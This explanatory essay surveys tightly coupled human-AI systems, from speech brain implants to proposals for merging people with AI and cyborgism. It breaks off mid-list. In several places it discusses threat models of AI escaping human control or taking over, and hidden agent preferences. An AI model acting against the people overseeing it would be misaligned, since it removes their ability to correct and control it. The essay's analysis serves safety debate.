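# Tightly coupled human-AI systems and their safety tradeoffs

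## What it means for a person and an AI to be tightly coupled

A tightly coupled human-AI system consists of a person and an AI program that exchange signals continuously or very often, adapt to each other, and produce one joint output. A man whose brain implant turns his attempts at speech into text is part of such a system. A translator who works through a book sentence by sentence with a machine's suggestions on her screen is perhaps part of one too. In a loosely coupled system, the person hands over a task or a question and gets back a result she can inspect before using it. Discussions of AI safety mostly assume a separated system, which is more distant still, where an AI does whole tasks on its own while people supervise it from outside.

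People who have thought about these designs disagree about which is safest. Some want to merge human brains with AI so closely that the two count as one agent. Others want AI to extend a person who does all the steering (choosing the goal and direction of the work, as distinct from carrying it out). A third group would keep people and AI separate so that each can check or stop the other.

A person can use AI for the same job in different ways. In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to distinguish cognition that a person has externalised, extended or internalised. A woman who wants a Portuguese novel in English externalises the work if she sends the file to a batch service and gets the whole book back. She extends her cognition if she works every day with an interactive assistant, leaving it the easy passages, translating the hard ones herself and correcting any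 nonsense it produces. She internalises the machine's better techniques if she learns them by reading its translations and then translates without it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add that someone who knows even a little of both languages will do much better with the interactive assistant than she or the program would do alone, because she learns where it fails. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it, and translation software has improved a great deal since.

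In their terms, the interactive assistant is an extender. They define an extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a thinker so as to enable or improve cognition, with the condition that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when the element is absent. This excludes a drug that sharpens attention, because it acts inside the head, and a rule of thumb, because it stays with the person who has learned it. It also excludes the batch service, which works apart from the translator's thinking and so is not coupled to it. The words "more than" allow for a person who, without the tool, ends up worse off than she was before she had it.

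Hernández-Orallo and Vold also give a notation, in which A is the person and E is the tool. It applies to the translator as follows.

- A[E] is the extended person: the translator at work with her assistant, considered as one individual whose abilities now include what the assistant supplies.
- A + E is a team. She translates some chapters, the machine translates others, and what matters is what the pair can do together.
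- A ← E is replacement. The publisher sends the novel to the batch service and stops sending it to her.
- AE, without brackets, is the person who has internalised the tool. She translates as the machine taught her to, and she no longer needs it.
- A[∅] is the person whose extender has gone. (∅ is the usual symbol for an empty set.)

It is hard to distinguish a human using an extender, A[E], from a human and an AI working as a team, A + E, because both involve a human and a machine on the same task and both can outperform either party alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold identify two differences. An extender changes how the human approaches the task, whereas the AI in a team isn't designed to change how the human thinks. An extender also lacks autonomy because it has no task of its own, so they call this extension rather than collaboration. Current language models complicate the distinction somewhat,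 because the same model can finish a translator's sentence or, as an agent, translate a whole book. It seems better to treat "extender" as a description of how a tool is being used than as a kind of software. This fits their own remark that the answer depends on the degree of coupling, integration and interaction.

Tight coupling doesn't require a complicated tool or a user who understands how it works. Someone with a calculator only has to internalise the buttons. Unlike a calculator or a notebook, an AI extender carries out cognitive processes itself and can build a model of its user, learning what she tends to miss and adapting its help. This makes the extension more powerful, but it also gives the tool far more influence over her than a notebook could have.

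The idea goes back to at least 1960, when J. C. R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis". Most people then thought of computers as machines for automating calculation. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed what became known as the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the skull can form part of a person's mind. Their parity argument is that if a process that runs partly through a notebook does the same computational work as one that runs wholly in the brain, its location is no reason to deny that it is thinking. To count as part of the mind, the notebook must be constantly present in the person's life, easy to reach and reliable, as a brain usually is. The thesis goes further than the common view that thinking depends on tools, because it treats the tool as part of the thinking, in the way that a region of the brain is.

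Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that the parity argument has a gap when applied to AI. The argument likens an outer resource to an inner one, but if an AI gives someone an ability that no brain has ever had, nothing inside the head is comparable to it. Other philosophers have argued for extended cognition on different grounds, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold simply adopt the view that extenders can go beyond what brains do. Whether extenders count as part of the mind matters little for safety, because an experimenter can find out what a translator loses when her AI assistant disappears without first settling that question.

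### The neural interface

A neural interface, or brain-computer interface, reads signals from the nervous system, writes signals to it, or both. Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-computer interface*, explain that an interface of the reading kind records brain activity with sensors, either on the scalp, where signals blur together over centimetres, or in the brain tissue, where an electrode can pick out a single neuron. A program called the decoder cleans the recording, finds features that the person can reliably change, and turns them into a command. A device carries out the command, and the person sees the result and adjusts, which closes the loop. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a speech interface of this kind used by a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS),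 which had paralysed him and made his speech hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model assembles the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them with his gaze or a cursor. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and averaged 56 words a minute.

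The decoder in this loop is the clearest case of an AI that is useful only through a human. An extender is defined by what the person loses without it, but this decoder also depends on the person. A batch translator will produce English for anyone who sends it Portuguese, and even the interactive assistant could produce a passable draft without its user. A speech decoder can do nothing without signals from a brain, and its output is useful only as an estimate of what one particular man is trying to say. Its language model depends on him less, because it ranks English word sequences and could rank anybody's. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, accordingly recommends that evaluations separate the neural evidence from the language model's contribution.

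In these devices, the user and the decoder also adapt to each other. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025), a study of interfaces that read imagined movements from the scalp, calls this a "two-learner problem". The user has to learn to produce brain patterns that the decoder can tell apart, while the decoder has to adjust as those patterns drift. According to *From Neurons to Conversation*, this mutual adaptation can speed up learning, but it can also set off unstable feedback loops and make it hard to tell which side is responsible when performance improves. The review concludes from models of this interaction that a decoder that scores slightly lower on recorded data can serve the user better if it stays steady enough for them to learn.

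In the study by Card and colleagues, the man and his speech decoder both learned over months of use. He began by voicing his attempts at speech and later moved to silent mouthing, which tired him less, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests that asked him to repeat set sentences, the decoder got 96.5% of words right when he mouthed them silently and more than 99% when he voiced them, possibly because the two ways of speaking produce different neural activity. Meanwhile, software kept recalibrating the decoder in the background, and the researchers replaced parts of it. His results over those months reflect both his learning and the decoder's, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

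Few people live with such a device so far. In November 2026, Neuralink said it had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for LINK, which it called the first pivotal US trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026), reports that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by then and that the implant remains investigational.

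### Closeness and control

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems along three axes. The first is the cognitive complexity of the AI. The second is human feedback control, the degree to which the person regulates the interaction. The third is the depth of exchange, which covers how rich the flow of information between human and machine is, how much information flows per unit of time, and how long the flow persists. Because human control has its own axis, it need not rise or fall steadily as systems range from separation to merging.

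Solé and colleagues then divide this space into three regions. In an instrumental hybrid, the AI is simple, the exchange is limited and the person keeps firm control. Their examples include robot vacuum cleaners, classical decision-support tools and ELIZA, an early text chatbot. A co-operative hybrid joins a capable human and a capable AI through a moderate or low exchange, such as when someone collaborates with a large language model. The two must keep enough goals in common for the arrangement to last, which takes continuing effort. An integrated hybrid has a complex AI and a deep exchange, so perception, control and decision-making are spread across the person and the machine. They place prospective brain-computer interfaces in this region, along with people who are tightly coupled to language models.

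Integrated hybrids can be regulated or dysregulated, depending on how much control the person keeps. In a regulated hybrid, the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the coupled system does. Solé and colleagues expect tight coupling to help in this case, because corrections travel quickly and misalignment has less time to do harm. In a dysregulated hybrid, which they call a "humanbot", the coupling is just as tight but the person's feedback has weakened, so the loop amplifies errors, dependence or delusions instead of damping them. They suggest that this can result from cognitive impairment, emotional imbalance, isolation, or attachment to a chatbot that offers constant positive reinforcement. Intelligent people can also lose the ability to stabilise the exchange.

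This map is presented as conceptual, with no metric. The placement of systems relative to one another is a matter of judgement, and the claim that close links make good control more effective is a conjecture. The diagram's caption also labels one axis human cognitive complexity, while the text calls it human feedback control. The text's version has to be the right one here, because the split between regulated and dysregulated hybrids makes no sense without it. It is also unclear where today's speech decoder belongs. Its exchange with the person is about as deep as any, but the AI does one narrow task, which puts the decoder in a part of the map that none of the three named classes covers.

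Even so, the map correctly separates how closely a person and a machine are linked from how much control the person has. The man with the speech implant and a lonely person who talks to a flattering chatbot all day both exchange language with a machine for hours. The man with the implant checks the screen, rates each sentence, and can switch on a privacy mode that stops the recording. He corrected 12.9% of about 183,000 sentences through the interface. The lonely person may check nothing, and so have far less control over a comparably close link. Control also varies when the link is loose. Someone can closely control a simple robot while exchanging very little information with it, and an office can let a remote automated system run for years without anyone looking at what it does.

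Baum and Laux (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, working from the law and theory of human oversight. They ask two questions about any person who works with an AI system. The first, a causal question, is whether the system can produce any output without her contribution. If it can't, she is "in the loop". If it runs by default and she can step in to change or stop it, she is "on the loop". The second is whether she could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. If so, her intelligence and the system's are complementary. If her judgement could not have had that content without the system's representations, they are hybrid. The answers to the two questions can combine in any way, and Baum and Laux give a case for all four combinations.

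| | Complementary: she could reach the judgement independently | Hybrid: her judgement depends on the system's representations |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop: no output without her** | A judge weighs a reoffending-risk score alongside other evidence and then decides | A surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see |
| **On the loop: the system runs unless she intervenes** | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when needed | A clinician oversees an intensive-care warning system whose predictions have, over time, reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger |

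Baum and Laux chose these cases to fill the boxes, so the table shows that the combinations are possible, not how common they are. They grant that hybrid thinking usually goes with being in the loop, because constant involvement produces it. But they also argue that frequent exchange is not enough to make thinking hybrid. A translator could receive hundreds of suggestions an hour and still judge each one using her own knowledge of Portuguese. They further argue that a person can be necessary to a system without controlling it. An employee who has to click "approve" before anything happens, and always clicks it, is necessary but exercises no judgement. Similarly, the speech decoder is useless without its user, but that alone does not show that he steers it.

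The difference matters for measurement too. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, argue that AI has moved from being a tool, through being a social agent, towards being a part of the user's self, and they suggest ways to put a number on the coupling. One is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's over repeated interaction. Write H for the sequence of human decisions, M for the machine's, and S for uncertainty (entropy, in information theory). Then

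I(H; M) = S(H) − S(H | M),

which is the amount by which knowing the machine's decisions reduces uncertainty about the person's. The quantity is symmetric: swap H and M and the answer stays the same. A translator who accepts every suggestion and an assistant that has learned to anticipate her every choice can therefore earn the same high score, although she steers in one case and barely steers in the other. As a measure of closeness it is reasonable, but it cannot serve as a measure of control. Gutoreva and colleagues also propose looking at how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. That would come nearer, provided the comparison included what she would have written with no suggestion in front of her.

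### How much safety research has looked at extenders

In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed "social coupling" among the characteristics that could affect safety, arguing that the boundary between a person's cognition and the AI that supports it is often hard to find. The following year, much the same team tried to measure how much attention such systems had received.

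*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), a survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists ten kinds of AI system, which it calls artefacts. Researchers from several disciplines proposed candidates separately, then revised them in rounds until they agreed on the list. Most discussions of risk concern the agent, which perceives an environment and acts in it. The estimator maps inputs to predictions, as a diagnostic model does. The others are the provider, dialoguer, creator, extractor, organism, optimiser, swarm and extender. The survey describes the extender as a system that regularly augments or compensates the capabilities of another system, and gives as examples a memory assistant for people with dementia, a smart navigator and a brain implant.

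They then searched AI Topics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for documents from 1970 to 2017. The search returned about 111,000, of which about 11,000 were research papers and most of the rest came from the media. The researchers matched lists of keywords against titles, abstracts and metadata, so that "classifier", for instance, counted as a mention of an estimator. With more than 100 further keywords, they identified about 21,000 documents that touched on safety, only about 1,500 of them research papers.

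Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot the extender's share of mentions over time but don't give a number for it. Their other figures imply that it was at most about a tenth in AI research as a whole by the end of the period, since estimators, agents, optimisers, extractors and creators took about 90% of all mentions, and extenders shared the rest with providers, dialoguers, organisms and swarms. The shares in safety documents were broadly similar but varied more sharply from year to year. Agents were linked to by far the widest range of safety issues. They also found that safety researchers tended to take up a kind of system roughly five years after it became popular in the wider field, and that they neglected the kinds that never became dominant.

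The count is crude. It would not include a brain implant paper among those on extenders if the paper used none of the listed words, and it gave a passing mention as much weight as a whole study. It also stops in 2017, before chat assistants came into general use, so it doesn't show the balance of research in 2026. But it is decent evidence that the field formed its habits around systems that act by themselves, as did many of the rules that regulators later wrote.

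Misjudging what kind of system one is using can directly cause harm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some accidents with "self-driving" cars happened because people mistook the car for an agent when it was an extender, a machine not yet meant to drive without them. They add that names such as "auto-pilot" made this mistake easier to make.

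## The case for merging people with AI through neural interfaces

The best-known supporters of merging people with AI come from the technology industry. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the newer company Merge Labs. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended the idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

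Musk, Altman and Buterin all expect someone to build AI far more capable than any human, whether or not that is wise. In 2015 Musk told the blogger Tim Urban that people shouldn't build it. By 2017, when Urban published *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* on his site Wait But Why, Musk had concluded that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop AI "in a way that's good". Altman has written that superhuman AI will happen unless humanity destroys itself first. Buterin thinks only a world government able to find every small group with its own graphics chips could prevent it forever. Their plan to merge assumes that prevention fails, so anyone who thinks governments could hold such AI back for a long time has much less reason to want merging.

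People use the word "merge" loosely. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), the philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three things that neural interfaces might do, following an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

- Enhancement makes a person more capable, for example by giving her a new sense or helping her think. The AI remains a separate thing.
- A merge joins the person and the AI into one agent.
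- An alignment aid records brain activity and uses it to train AI, in the hope that the AI learns more accurately what people want.

Enhancement and merging both need a device that can write to the brain as well as read from it. Long assumes reading alone would be enough for the alignment aid. He also says it isn't clear what merging would look like, and that the idea seemed quite unpopular among AI safety researchers.

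### The identity argument

Musk gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2016 interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People already have a digital extension of themselves, and the only trouble is that the connection to it is slow.
2. A good enough link between that extension and the cortex would make the person and the AI a single being, which Musk calls an "AI-human symbiote".
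3. An AI that is part of someone cannot also be her enemy.
4. If anyone who wants the link can have it, no small group ends up with all the power that AI brings.

Musk concluded that nobody would then have to fear an AI dictator, because "we are the AI collectively". His conclusion depends on the third step, which he doesn't state.

The fourth step, wide access, is meant to stop a few people from monopolising AI. The other steps deal with the danger that an AI might escape human control, which a merge is supposed to prevent. Musk described both dangers to Urban and compared the monopoly to Superman, saying it would be fine if everyone came from Krypton, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem.

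Urban explains why people can't assume that AI will remain theirs. Cars and ordinary computers belong to people by default because they are mindless. Something that thinks better than any human might not be content to be an extension of people, who would then be to it roughly what other animals are to people now. Merging is meant to keep the AI from becoming a separate party.

Urban argues that an AI wired to a brain would count as part of the person because people are already cyborgs. A phone is as much "you" as your vocal cords, he says, since both are tools for moving thoughts from one brain to another, and it doesn't matter which side of the skull an ability comes from. This is close to Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis. It also complicates the case for implants, because if location doesn't matter, moving the AI closer to the neurons can't by itself make it more a part of the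 person. On Urban's reasoning, an implant improves the speed of the link, and he describes the change as an upgrade from "low-bandwidth" to "high-bandwidth" cyborgs.

Altman argues in *The Merge* that two species will fight if they want the same thing and only one can have it, so everyone should want to be on one team whose members care about each other. He says the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". A friendship with a chatbot involves no neural interface and leaves two agents, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold would write as A + E. Altman's argument therefore rests more on shared goals than on identity, and teammates can still come into conflict.

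The identity argument supports only one of Long's three proposals, the merge, because an enhanced person would still face a separate AI. The argument also needs more than a physical connection. Musk told Urban that if AI is linked to the will of a large number of people, the outcome will be one that many people want, "because it would be a function of their will". That doesn't quite follow, because an outcome can depend only very slightly on people's wishes, or on wishes that the AI itself has shaped. Adding up many people's wills also doesn't settle what happens when they want incompatible things.

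Musk's emphasis may have shifted. He and Altman have both called humanity a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Altman used the phrase for the fate that merging would avoid. In a passage that Dataconomy quotes, he guesses that people will either start up digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out what a successful merge looks like. Musk also long used the phrase as a warning. In October 2026, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*, in International Business Times UK, reported that he had recast it as a possible success, in which humanity spreads superintelligence beyond Earth. He is still concerned about AI safety. But if starting up machine intelligence can count as success, people don't have to be part of the machine, and the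 identity argument becomes somewhat less urgent.

### The bandwidth argument

A person guiding an AI currently tells it what she wants and follows what it is doing by typing, speaking, reading and listening. A fast AI can do a great deal between two of her sentences, so she must either slow it down or lose track of it, unless the link between them gains bandwidth, the amount of information it can carry per second.

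The argument assumes that people could communicate much more of what is in their brains if they had a better channel. Musk's example is a bouquet of flowers, which he can picture clearly but would need many words to describe even approximately. The writer Ramez Naam suggested to Urban that someone might imagine an object while a computer, which is better at predicting how physical things behave, filled in the constraints and gave feedback.

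Urban and Naam also described four levels of access to knowledge. At the first, a user silently asks for a fact and the answer appears as text in her mind's eye. At the second, she asks and knows the answer a second later. At the third, she knows it as soon as she wants it, and can't tell whether it came from the network or her own memory. The fourth would give her deep understanding, as if she had read *Moby-Dick* and formed opinions about it. Naam thought all four were possible but that the last would take a very long time, if it ever came. The third level is probably the clearest description anyone has given of what a merge would feel like. A user at that level would also have no easy way of knowing which of her beliefs to check.

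Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain recordings taken without surgery into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thinking. The AI would then be "a natural, joyful extension of you" and no longer a brilliant colleague you struggle to keep up with. In a scene set in 2027, she puts on a headband and looks over charts made by an AI agent. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns her "vague thoughts" into a written instruction and sends it to the agent. When she finds the chart labels confusing, the agent receives an instruction to relabel them. When she wonders whether a mathematical technique might be useful after all, the agent starts working on it.

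Bashkansky, an employee of the company, calls her forecast optimistic. The extra speed in it would come from the model, which fills out her vague thoughts from what it has learned about language and the kinds of things she might say. Some of the content of each instruction is therefore the model's guess, and the rate at which information leaves her brain may have grown much less than the rate at which she gives instructions. Musk assured Urban that nobody would transmit a thought without willing it, just as nobody speaks without willing it, but in Bashkansky's scene thoughts are sent automatically, and a passing one is enough to start the agent working.

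A faster link would help a person direct an AI that remains separate from her, so the bandwidth argument supports enhancement at least as much as merging. A faster link could also help Long's alignment aid, because it depends on getting more information out of the brain.

### The incentive argument

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that if people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less incentive to leave the high-level planning to the AI, and that the AI is less likely to do something on its own that conflicts with human values. For example, most image generators of the time took one instruction and did everything else. He would prefer tools that let the artist and the AI revise a picture together in real time.

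Keeping people involved in an AI system's decisions is difficult because every human step takes time and effort. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that in a competitive world, whoever hands all decisions to the machines is "the side that's going to win". He expects a brain-computer interface to cut the time for a two-way exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and to reduce the mental effort, which would let people stay involved with little competitive disadvantage.

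A little arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Suppose that in each round of work the machine takes time m, communication takes time c, and the person's own thinking takes time t. Removing her makes the work faster by a factor of

(m + c + t) / m.

In an invented example of a person working with an AI, the machine takes 1 second, communication takes 4 and the person's thinking takes 1, so a round lasts 6 seconds. Removing the person makes the work six times as fast. If a neural interface cuts communication to 4 milliseconds, a round lasts about 2 seconds and removing the person only doubles the speed. The temptation to remove them shrinks, as Buterin says it would. But if the machine then becomes a thousand times faster, taking 1 millisecond, the person's thinking takes up nearly all of each round, and removing them makes the work about a thousand times as fast. A faster link keeps people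 in the loop only while their own thinking isn't the slow part, which depends on human speeds that experimenters have measured.

This may be why Buterin's plan goes beyond interfaces. He expects a superintelligent AI to think perhaps a thousand times faster than people, and he says that no combination of humans using tools with their hands could match it. The later stages of his plan, which he admits "get weird", include improving the brain through biology and eventually uploading minds to computers. He acknowledges that people worry about such steps because they are irreversible and could give the powerful a further advantage.

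He told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence will run the world, so the remaining question is whether it will be human or artificial. He wants it to be human because he fears a future in which people are like pets, with no say in what happens, even if the AI neither kills nor oppresses them. He added that he could be totally wrong about the path and that people should explore perhaps ten paths at once.

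Buterin's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that merging could arrive in time and compared it to building an aeroplane around a bird, which would only slow the plane down. Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is hard to specify. He argued that success in the human world often depends on political games, which people have evolved to play, and that AI companies already build on human intelligence when they train models on text and video that people made. This is a fair reason to think that human minds contain something useful to AI, but a weaker reason to keep a living person attached, since a model can learn from existing material. Buterin accepted that competition might eventually eliminate the human part.

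He also made a political argument. Many people who work on AI are reluctant to believe that their own product is dangerous. If brain-computer interfaces became an industry with billions of dollars behind it, he suggested, its members would have a commercial reason to argue that AI fully separate from humans is the bad kind. This approach would also give developers something to build, whereas much of the AI safety movement seemed to him to be telling them just to stop.

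The incentive argument requires only that keeping humans involved be a small disadvantage, not that a person and an AI become one agent. Enhancement could achieve this, but so could a good enough external tool. Buterin's more recent remarks fit this looser reading, since a person can act on them without an implant. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a May 2026 conversation with Sophia Dew and Binji Pande, covers the risk of relying too much on automated systems and the growing importance of learning and thinking for oneself.

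### Brain data as a training aid

The most modest proposal in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* is to use the interfaces as an alignment aid, and the argument for it is separate from the others. Someone who answers questions at a computer for half an hour produces a limited amount of text. Long suggests that also recording her brain activity would yield far more data in the same time, and perhaps better data, since an AI could learn something about how she thinks as well as what she writes. He describes three uses, most of which came out of conversations with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

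Developers who train a model to copy what people write could also train it to copy part of the accompanying brain signal. Brain recordings could also provide better feedback. In many training methods a person approves or rejects an AI's answer, and a recording might capture a much more detailed reaction than yes or no. A commenter on the essay imagined a single answer scoring 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringiness and 7 for being funny, which are more scales than anyone could report on at once. A third use is to narrow down which values a person might hold, since her words and behaviour are usually consistent with several possibilities.

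Long calls all of these ideas very sketchy. A feedback system would first have to learn which signals go with which feelings, and it might turn out no better than asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10. Video, pupil size and heart rate also provide extra information, but the safety researchers he spoke to knew of no work that used them, partly because language is cheaper and there was still so much to learn from it. The main attraction is that recordings from outside the skull might be enough, so this proposal doesn't have to wait for better implants.

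*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour meeting at which 16 researchers and other specialists listed and compared ways neurotechnology could help with AI alignment. They arrived at six: extracting human knowledge from brain data, enhancing people, studying how people form values, emulating whole brains, using brain signals as a reward for AI, and "cyborgism", which interleaves human thinking with AI-generated thinking. The participants judged that the approaches with the greatest potential benefit were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and they worried that the hardware would arrive after human-level AI. They expected cyborgism, the closest of the six to merging, to be slow and hard to achieve without a correspondingly large benefit. These rankings are little more than informed first impressions, because they were made quickly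 and a different self-selected group ranked the ideas on each measure.

### What the companies are building

Merge Labs launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million, one of the largest investments in the field. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), its investors expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. The backers included OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game executive Gabe Newell, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Sam Altman co-founded the company in a personal capacity, alongside three researchers and two other technology entrepreneurs.

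*Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI, makes the bandwidth argument in support of a product. It says that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent". OpenAI expects brain-computer interfaces to let anyone interact with AI seamlessly, and to depend on AI that can interpret a person's intent from limited and noisy signals. It plans to work with Merge Labs on scientific AI models. The announcement calls for safe interfaces, but it doesn't claim that they would make AI easier to control or less likely to turn against people. Merge Labs' stated mission, to bridge biological and artificial intelligence so as to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience", could describe either enhancement or a merge.

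Merge Labs plans to avoid implants in brain tissue. SiliconANGLE reports that it intends to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive information by ultrasound. The company grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that built an ultrasound system for imaging the brain. Several other companies also want to avoid surgery. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound. The futurist Ray Kurzweil became an adviser in September to Subsense, which plans to have people inhale nanoparticles through the nose (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

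Musk's fourth premise requires a link available to anyone who wants it, and few healthy people are likely to want an operation on the skull. But a device outside the skull picks up less, and Long wrote in 2021 that a merge would need breakthroughs in electrode materials and in the surgery to implant them. Electrodes also destroy some cells to record from others, and the workshop's organisers called the ratio of cells destroyed to cells recorded unacceptably high for use across a whole brain. They considered ultrasound promising because it passes easily through soft tissue, but put its basic resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre, several times the width of a typical neuron's cell body. Researchers are improving on that figure. Merge Labs is in effect betting that one device can provide both high bandwidth and easy access.

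Buterin argued in 2023 that a security-focused open-source movement should take the leading role in developing neural interfaces, ahead of closed companies and venture capital funds, because the devices would read from and write to people's minds.

Neuralink is further along, and the gap between its aims and its device is easier to see. *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reports Musk saying in June 2026 that its technology could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities" and restore speech, sight and the ability to walk. The implant is still investigational. Its first recipient, in January 2024, was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident. Fine threads in his motor cortex pick up electrical signals, and a computer turns them into cursor movements. When he plays chess, he chooses the move and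 uses the implant to make it. This is narrower than what Vance describes in *The Merge*, a 2026 feature for LIFE magazine, where he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

The other interfaces in use today likewise serve medical needs or research. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the man with ALS whose speech decoder Card and colleagues studied now works full time. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and they show that a decoder can follow a person's intentions closely for years. None of them makes an AI's knowledge or reasoning part of the user's own thought, so none has yet tested whether a merged AI would share its user's aims.

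In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use such a device in about eight to ten years (roughly 2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. Naam thought it might take fifty years before people began getting interfaces for reasons other than disability, and longer for most people to follow, though he said he hoped he was wrong. Musk was in a hurry because of AI. He said he had chosen implants over genetic improvement because a human takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time".

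## The case for AI that extends a person's thinking while the person steers

A person can work in a tight loop with an AI without an implant, by reading, sorting and editing a language model's output every few seconds. Some AI safety researchers think this is a safer way to get useful thinking out of AI than handing it whole tasks, provided the AI has no goals of its own and the person does all the steering.

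The fullest statement of this view is *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus. They wanted to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. They expected autonomous AI agents to eventually take control of the future from humans unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful work as possible out of AI before then without making that outcome arrive sooner. OpenAI had recently published a plan for language models to take over more and more alignment research under human supervision. Kees and janus thought the plan had attracted many objections but no strong alternative, so they offered one.

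### Why they distrust research agents

Language models in early 2023 drifted from their goals, lost track of long documents, knew nothing about the present except what the prompt contained, and did very uneven work. Anyone who wants a model to do research by itself has to fix these faults. But a system without them would pursue goals reliably over long periods and understand its own situation well, as a dangerous agent would. On this view, people who build automated alignment researchers are helping to build the kind of system they worry about. The benefit would also come late. A model that still has these faults can help only with narrow tasks, and by the time a model could transform alignment research, a dangerous agent would probably be close.

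Limiting the AI to answering questions doesn't get around this. A system that answers hard questions well has to break them into parts, keep track of its reasoning and draw on current facts, so its builders need much the same improvements. Kees and janus compare the problem to designing a missile. An engineer can improve the missile's shape and aim, but she can't predict the wind. Adding a computer that corrects the course in flight makes the missile much more useful because it now does some of the aiming. They admit that this is also a problem for their own plan, which needs AI that is very useful but hardly agentic.

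They also worry about whose preferences guide the research. An agent's preferences would influence many small decisions, and people couldn't easily inspect those preferences because they would be inside a neural network.

### How a predictor differs from an agent

A language model starts out as a predictor. In the first phase of its training it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of documents. Developers call the result a base model. For any text, it gives every possible next token a probability:

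p(next token | text so far).

A program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kees and janus call such a model a simulator because repeating this step plays out a plausible continuation of whatever document the user began.

In the usual textbook description, an agent has a score U for outcomes and takes the action a with the highest expected score, E[U | a]. Suppose an agent and a simulator are each halfway through an essay when someone rewrites a sentence. The agent works back towards its goal, while the simulator continues from the new sentence as if it had always been there, so a small change in wording can greatly change the rest of the essay. According to Kees and janus, a simulator never makes its prediction less accurate in order to steer the text.

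This makes base models awkward to use. Many documents that open with a question continue with more questions, so a base model may respond to a question with more questions. One mistake also makes further mistakes more likely, because the text now looks like it was written by someone who makes mistakes. Companies therefore tune their models to be helpful and inoffensive, often using human ratings of the answers. Kees and janus object that tuning makes a model more goal-directed and narrows what a user can get from it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction Kees wrote with two others, describes a common symptom called mode collapse, in which a tuned model gives much the same answer every time, even on settings meant to increase variety.

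The faults of a base model can be useful to someone who steers the work herself. The model has no memory of yesterday's discussion, so its earlier conclusions don't constrain its next attempt at the problem. It has no settled character, so it can produce arguments from anyone's point of view, even from premises that are plainly false. Its uneven quality also matters less, because a researcher who wants one excellent idea can discard many bad ones.

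### Branching, selecting and editing

In 2020, janus began spending hours a day with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and later built an interface called Loom for working with it.

1. The user writes an opening, perhaps the first lines of a conversation between two researchers about a problem she is stuck on.
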